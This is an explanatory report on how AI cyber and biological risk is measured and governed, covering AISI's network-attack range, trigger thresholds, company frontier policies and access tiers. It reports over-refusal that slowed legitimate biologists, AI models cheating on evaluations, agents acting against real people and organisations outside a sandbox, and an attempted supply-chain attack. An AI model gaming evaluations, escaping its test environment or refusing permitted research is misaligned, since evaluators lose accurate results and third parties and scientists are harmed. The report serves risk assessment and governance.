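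Analysts would also have to agree on which losses to include, especially lost sales, stolen money and the cost of defence, and on when to count many linked attacks as one incident. They could then report the yearly total and the frequency of very large events side by side, and a regulator could set a limit on each. Phishing would exceed the limit on the yearly total, and a plot to start a pandemic would exceed the limit on very large events, so a developer could act on both threats despite their differences.

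A separate column would describe in words any harms that have no credible dollar value. Any extra weight for disasters would also be separate from the estimates of deaths and dollars, so that someone who rejected the weight could remove it without redoing the rest.

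## What tests can show in each domain, and the thresholds built on them

With an agreed severity scale, a developer still has to estimate how many attacks people will attempt and how often they will succeed. Tests of AI models mainly help estimate the chance of success. For cyber attacks, evaluators can put a model in a simulated company network and count how often it takes over the whole network. For biological attacks, they can test knowledge, planning and some laboratory work, but nobody can ethically run a test that ends with the release of a pathogen. Capability thresholds depend on these tests, so they are generally easier to check for cyber attacks than for biological ones.

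### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. A model must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model works alone until it finishes or reaches a limit, usually 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that an attempt of that length costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

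Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The table combines AISI's results with those from Anterola and colleagues' paper and a 2026 joint assessment by AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Model | Date | Average steps out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
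| GPT-4o (10 million tokens) | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 or 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | Not reported | 6 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June 2026 | 11 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
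| Leading US models | July 2026 | 28.5 | Up to 7 of 10 |

Anterola and colleagues take GPT-5.5's count of 2 successes in 10 attempts from OpenAI's report on the model, while AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives 3 in 10. AISI may have tested a different version, since a chart caption in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* names "GPT-5.5-Cyber", but nobody has confirmed this. Chance could also explain the difference. A model with a 25% chance of success on each attempt would succeed exactly twice in ten attempts about 28% of the time, and exactly three times about 25% of the time.

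CAISI does not name the leading US models. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete the simulation. AISI's blog listed no newer results for the range as of late November 2026. AISI published a study of GPT-6 Astra in September, but it was about attacks the model carried out in simulations without permission.

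The range is therefore close to saturated, meaning the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them. Anterola and colleagues rated it unsaturated in July 2026, when the highest average in their table was 22 steps, but CAISI's figure of 28.5 made that rating out of date within weeks. AISI's shorter tasks have the same problem. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest ones on every attempt, and each would take an expert eight hours or more.

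A score also depends on how much computing the evaluator allows. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved models' performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, so a model that fails at one limit may succeed at a higher one. AISI also reports finding cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so evaluators need to check how a model reached its score.

### What the range leaves out

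The simulated network has no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. Its designers also guaranteed a route to full control, which an attacker on a real network cannot assume. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't show whether it could break in. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but that it is unclear whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

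Suppose a model completes the undefended range 60% of the time, but on a real network each of the 32 steps has a 2% chance of raising an alarm that ends the attack. The model would then succeed about 31% of the time (0.6 × 0.98³²). With a 5% chance per step, it would succeed about 12% of the time.

A 12% success rate might still suit a criminal. At $85 an attempt, each success would cost about $730, far less than a small firm might pay in ransom. The same rate would suit a spy much less, because someone who needs access to one particular network may get only one chance before its owner is on guard. Defenders therefore affect the results more for rare, targeted attacks than for common crime.

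AISI plans ranges with active monitoring and people who respond to the attack. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reaches a similar conclusion, but warns that tests with active defenders are much more complex and expensive.

The range also does not measure the ability to write the elite exploits that a destructive worm needs. CAISI tested that skill separately with ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The leading models turned about 20 of the 41 flaws into full control of the program. Kimi K3 managed none, although it had completed the network attack once. Exploit tests therefore deserve more weight than the range in modeling worms.

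Fraud makes up most of the losses reported to the FBI, but the range doesn't test for it. A model could be dangerously good at deceiving people and still be unable to complete any step of a network attack. AISI has developed a separate method for measuring how much models help with three fraud and cybercrime scenarios.

According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, some sceptics also argue that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its release did not lead to a catastrophe. This is fair evidence against the most alarming predictions, but weak evidence against a modest rise in crime or in the yearly chance of a worm, since neither would be visible within months. OpenAI had also added safeguards to GPT-5.5, whereas evaluators usually test models with safeguards switched off.

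Cyber tests can cause harm. Evaluators can test a whole cyber attack because computers can simulate one, but only if the model stays inside the simulation. AISI disclosed that during a routine evaluation, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they already trust.

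### Partial tests in biology

Anterola and colleagues judge the candidate tests in each domain by Murray and colleagues' criteria for a suitable benchmark. The table summarises their judgements and uses newer results from CAISI for the network range and from Anthropic for the virology scores.

| Test | Room to improve? | Validated beyond its maker? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyber** | | | |
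| The Last Ones | Little | Partly; AISI and CAISI | A whole network attack after the break-in |
| Cybench | Little; about 93% solved | Yes | Separate hacking puzzles |
| BountyBench | Yes | Yes | One stage of an attack |
| CyberGym, full set | Yes; about 20% solved | Partly | Showing that known flaws are exploitable |
| **Biological** | | | |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Yes; up to 59%, against 22% for experts | Yes | Practical knowledge for engineering |
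| Long written questions on biological threats | No | Yes | Planning |
| ProtocolQA | Little | Yes | Finding faults in laboratory procedures |
| TroubleshootingBench | Yes | Partly; OpenAI only | Practical knowledge for engineering and preparation |
| Predicting what genetic sequences do | Yes | Partly; Anthropic only | Engineering |
| Expert uplift trials | No fixed maximum | Partly; Anthropic only | Most stages, in writing |

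No biological test is unsaturated, independently validated and complete all at once. The virology test is unsaturated and independently validated, but it covers only one part of an attack. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to covering the whole attack, but other researchers cannot repeat them.

The cyber range is also imperfect, because the best models now nearly complete it, but AISI can make it harder by adding defenders and more machines. A more realistic biological test would require laboratories, volunteers and harmless substitutes for dangerous agents, and some stages have no safe substitute.

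The two kinds of test also play different roles in the formula for expected harm. A cyber range gives a success probability directly, although under artificial conditions. A virology score doesn't give the probability of success at any stage of an attack, so experts have to judge how much access to a model with that score would help an attacker at a particular stage.

### From a test result to a trigger

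Anterola and colleagues propose a series of increasingly serious cyber triggers, as models progress from helping with attacks, to finding flaws on their own, to breaking into well-defended targets. The lowest trigger would require extra safeguards when a model's rate of completing the network range is distinguishable from zero. Evaluators would have to fix the number of attempts, the computing budget and the software around the model in advance.

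One lucky attempt can trigger the rule, which is what Anterola and colleagues meant to prevent by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to exceed zero. With the type of interval they use (Clopper–Pearson), the lower end exceeds zero whenever a model finishes even once, so Kimi K3's single success in ten attempts would set off the trigger. A model with a true success rate of 5% would finish at least once in about 40% of ten-attempt tests.

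If the lower end of a 95% interval had to exceed 5%, a model would need at least three completions in ten attempts. Under that rule, GPT-5.5 would trigger safeguards by AISI's count but not by the count Anterola and colleagues use. More attempts would reduce the role of chance, and 100 attempts at $85 each would cost $8,500, which is very little for a company that trains such models.

Anterola and colleagues prefer a threshold of zero because it is harder to dispute than a cut-off such as 5%, and because no model before 2026 completed the range. Those are good reasons to use zero as a cautious tripwire, but weaker reasons to treat every model that crosses it alike, since Kimi K3 and the best US models have now all crossed it.

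Biology has no comparable trigger because the expert estimates needed for one do not exist yet. A high score on a virology test would not work as a trigger, because leading models already score above the expert average.

### How three companies word their thresholds

A capability-based threshold describes what a model can do, and an outcome-based one describes the harm that would follow. The table compares OpenAI's "High" level with the nearest equivalents at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Anterola and colleagues sort the cyber thresholds into these two types, but the biological ones fit them less neatly.

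| Company and policy | Cyber threshold | Type | Biological threshold | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Capability | Gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, to create known threats | Capability, as uplift |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Outcome | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Outcome |
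| Anthropic, 2026 | None | None | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophe | Mostly capability, as uplift |

An evaluator can check much of OpenAI's cyber threshold by giving a model realistic targets. Google DeepMind's also requires estimating how many people would use the model's help and how much damage they would do, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Outcome-based thresholds are closer to what people care about, but in biology they are also the hardest to check.

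Faced with this uncertainty, developers have in effect begun to add safeguards for biology unless they can rule out the danger. OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that GPT-5 reached the High level for biology, but treated the model as if it did. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

Vague wording also makes thresholds hard to apply. Anterola and colleagues report that in April 2026 Anthropic considered the lower biological threshold too loosely worded to judge with confidence. It said the upper threshold's phrase about "significant help", read literally, would already apply to many models. Anthropic revised the upper threshold in version 3.3 of its policy, which took effect on 26 May 2026, to more closely match the threat it had in mind.

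OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) may also change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began a rewrite after its AI agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face. OpenAI also says in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for the European Union's AI Act, that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, so one company's thresholds may not all use the same scale.

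### Two releases in April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyber, added safeguards, started a "Trusted Access" programme and published its test results. Mythos Preview would also have met OpenAI's definition of High, according to Anterola and colleagues, but it crossed no threshold at Anthropic because Anthropic had none for cyber attacks.

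In its earlier policy, Anthropic named cyber attacks as a possible threshold but said the right level and safeguards were not yet clear. It dropped cyber attacks as a category in the February 2026 rewrite, and the changes it lists up to version 3.3 do not restore the category.

Anterola and colleagues say that Mythos Preview substantially outperformed GPT-5.5, completing the range six times against two. But the six completions came from the newer version that AISI reported in May. AISI's April figure for the earlier version was three in ten, the same as its count for GPT-5.5. The companies therefore differ more clearly than their models, since they gave two models of roughly equal ability different formal treatment.

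Anthropic took precautions even without the threshold. Epoch AI describes an initiative worth more than $100 million that Anthropic launched alongside Mythos Preview to secure critical software. Anthropic also distinguishes the model from its "generally available models". Anthropic's precautions may have been at least as strong as OpenAI's.

Outsiders could compare OpenAI's test results with its published threshold and ask whether it had done what it promised, but they had no such rule to hold Anthropic to. Anthropic could have released the same model without precautions and broken no cyber commitment in its policy. California's law has a similar gap, because it penalises a developer for not following its own framework but not for lacking a threshold that its competitors have. A company that writes a precise threshold therefore takes on more legal risk than one that leaves it out.

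### The first model at OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's framework has a higher cyber level, "Critical". A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal. Neither Google DeepMind's 2025 framework nor Anthropic's policy has an equivalent level.

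On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for its forthcoming model Astra. On 1 September, after more tests, it reported in *Path to Astra* that the model met the level. According to OpenAI, if Astra has suitable tools and access, it can discover new weaknesses in a wide range of hardened systems and work out how to attack them, with no human directing it along the way. The company also said that the model needed stronger safeguards.

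The public version of AISI's range could not have confirmed this designation, because the Critical level concerns hardened systems and the range has no defenders. OpenAI relied on its own evaluations and on expert assessments. For a few weeks, it therefore applied a cyber threshold the way developers apply biological ones, acting on a danger it could not rule out. The advantage of cyber tests shrinks as the targets get harder to attack.

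OpenAI has since said more about the evidence it requires before a release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes several layers of protection and "safety cases", and says that OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Once a model crosses a threshold, the release decision depends on whether the safeguards work.

OpenAI's leaders have also proposed capability limits that would not depend on the type of attack. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, they would set the limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other evaluations. Perplexity would apply equally to every domain, which avoids the problem of separate templates. But it can't show whether a model is better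 at virology or at hacking, and OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that it misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from its internal code.

### Refusing requests and vetting users

After a model crosses a threshold, its developer has to decide which users the model will help. Suppose 5,000 of a chatbot's users want detailed help with dangerous pathogens, and five of them mean harm. Another 500,000 want help breaking into software, and 5,000 of them are criminals. Refusing everyone would turn away 4,995 legitimate users in biology and 495,000 in cybersecurity.

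With these invented numbers, refusals are less accurate in biology, where they block 999 legitimate users for every plotter, than in cybersecurity, where they block 99 for every criminal. The case for refusing biological requests depends on the small total number of people affected and on how much harm one plotter could do. A developer can therefore refuse a narrow set of requests and leave most biology students and doctors unaffected.

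Refusing cyber requests also weakens defence. A security engineer and a thief may both ask a model to find a flaw in software and show that it is exploitable, but the engineer wants to fix it. AISI calls these abilities "dual use" for this reason. If a developer's model refused both, more flaws would go unfixed, and the thief might still find them with another model.

With access tiers, a developer can give the public a model that declines advanced attack work and give vetted defenders fewer restrictions. In 2024, Anthropic planned a vetting process that would consider how trustworthy a partner was and how beneficial its intended use would be. More recently, it has also aimed its detection systems at the highest-risk attackers and their patterns of behaviour.

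Vetting can also go wrong, especially with state operators. Anterola and colleagues want auditors to measure how often vetting accepts the wrong people, how often attackers take over approved accounts and how well monitoring works. Without those figures, a developer can't show that restricting access has reduced the risk as much as it claims.

Legitimate biologists have a strong objection to broad refusals, because their questions can closely resemble an attacker's. In Anthropic's September 2026 report, a scientist studying how bird flu adapts to mammals could use only the company's weakest models. If that work was meant to prepare for a pandemic, the safeguard slowed it.

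Refusing even a few scientists could also affect thousands of patients if it delays a vaccine. In an epidemic that doubles every two months, as confirmed Ebola cases in Congo roughly did, there are about 8% more cases by the time a vaccine arrives a week late. Supporters of refusals can reply that a single successful attack might itself cause an epidemic, and that most scientists managed without AI until recently.

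An access tier for vetted biologists would answer much of the objection. Universities and public laboratories could vouch for their staff, and a developer could publish how many verified scientists its filters turn away. Vetting would be harder than in cybersecurity in one respect, because a biologist with approved access and bad intentions might need to succeed only once. AISI has tested whether AI coding agents can rebuild published biological tools from limited information, because restricting access to a tool protects less if people can recreate it.

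Refusals and tiers do little once a capable model has open weights. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Kimi K3 completed the network range about three months after Mythos Preview first did, though much less reliably. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests. For cyber attacks, tiers on closed models therefore mostly give defenders a few months' head start. AISI cautions against applying its estimate of the gap to other abilities, so the head start in biology could be longer or shorter.
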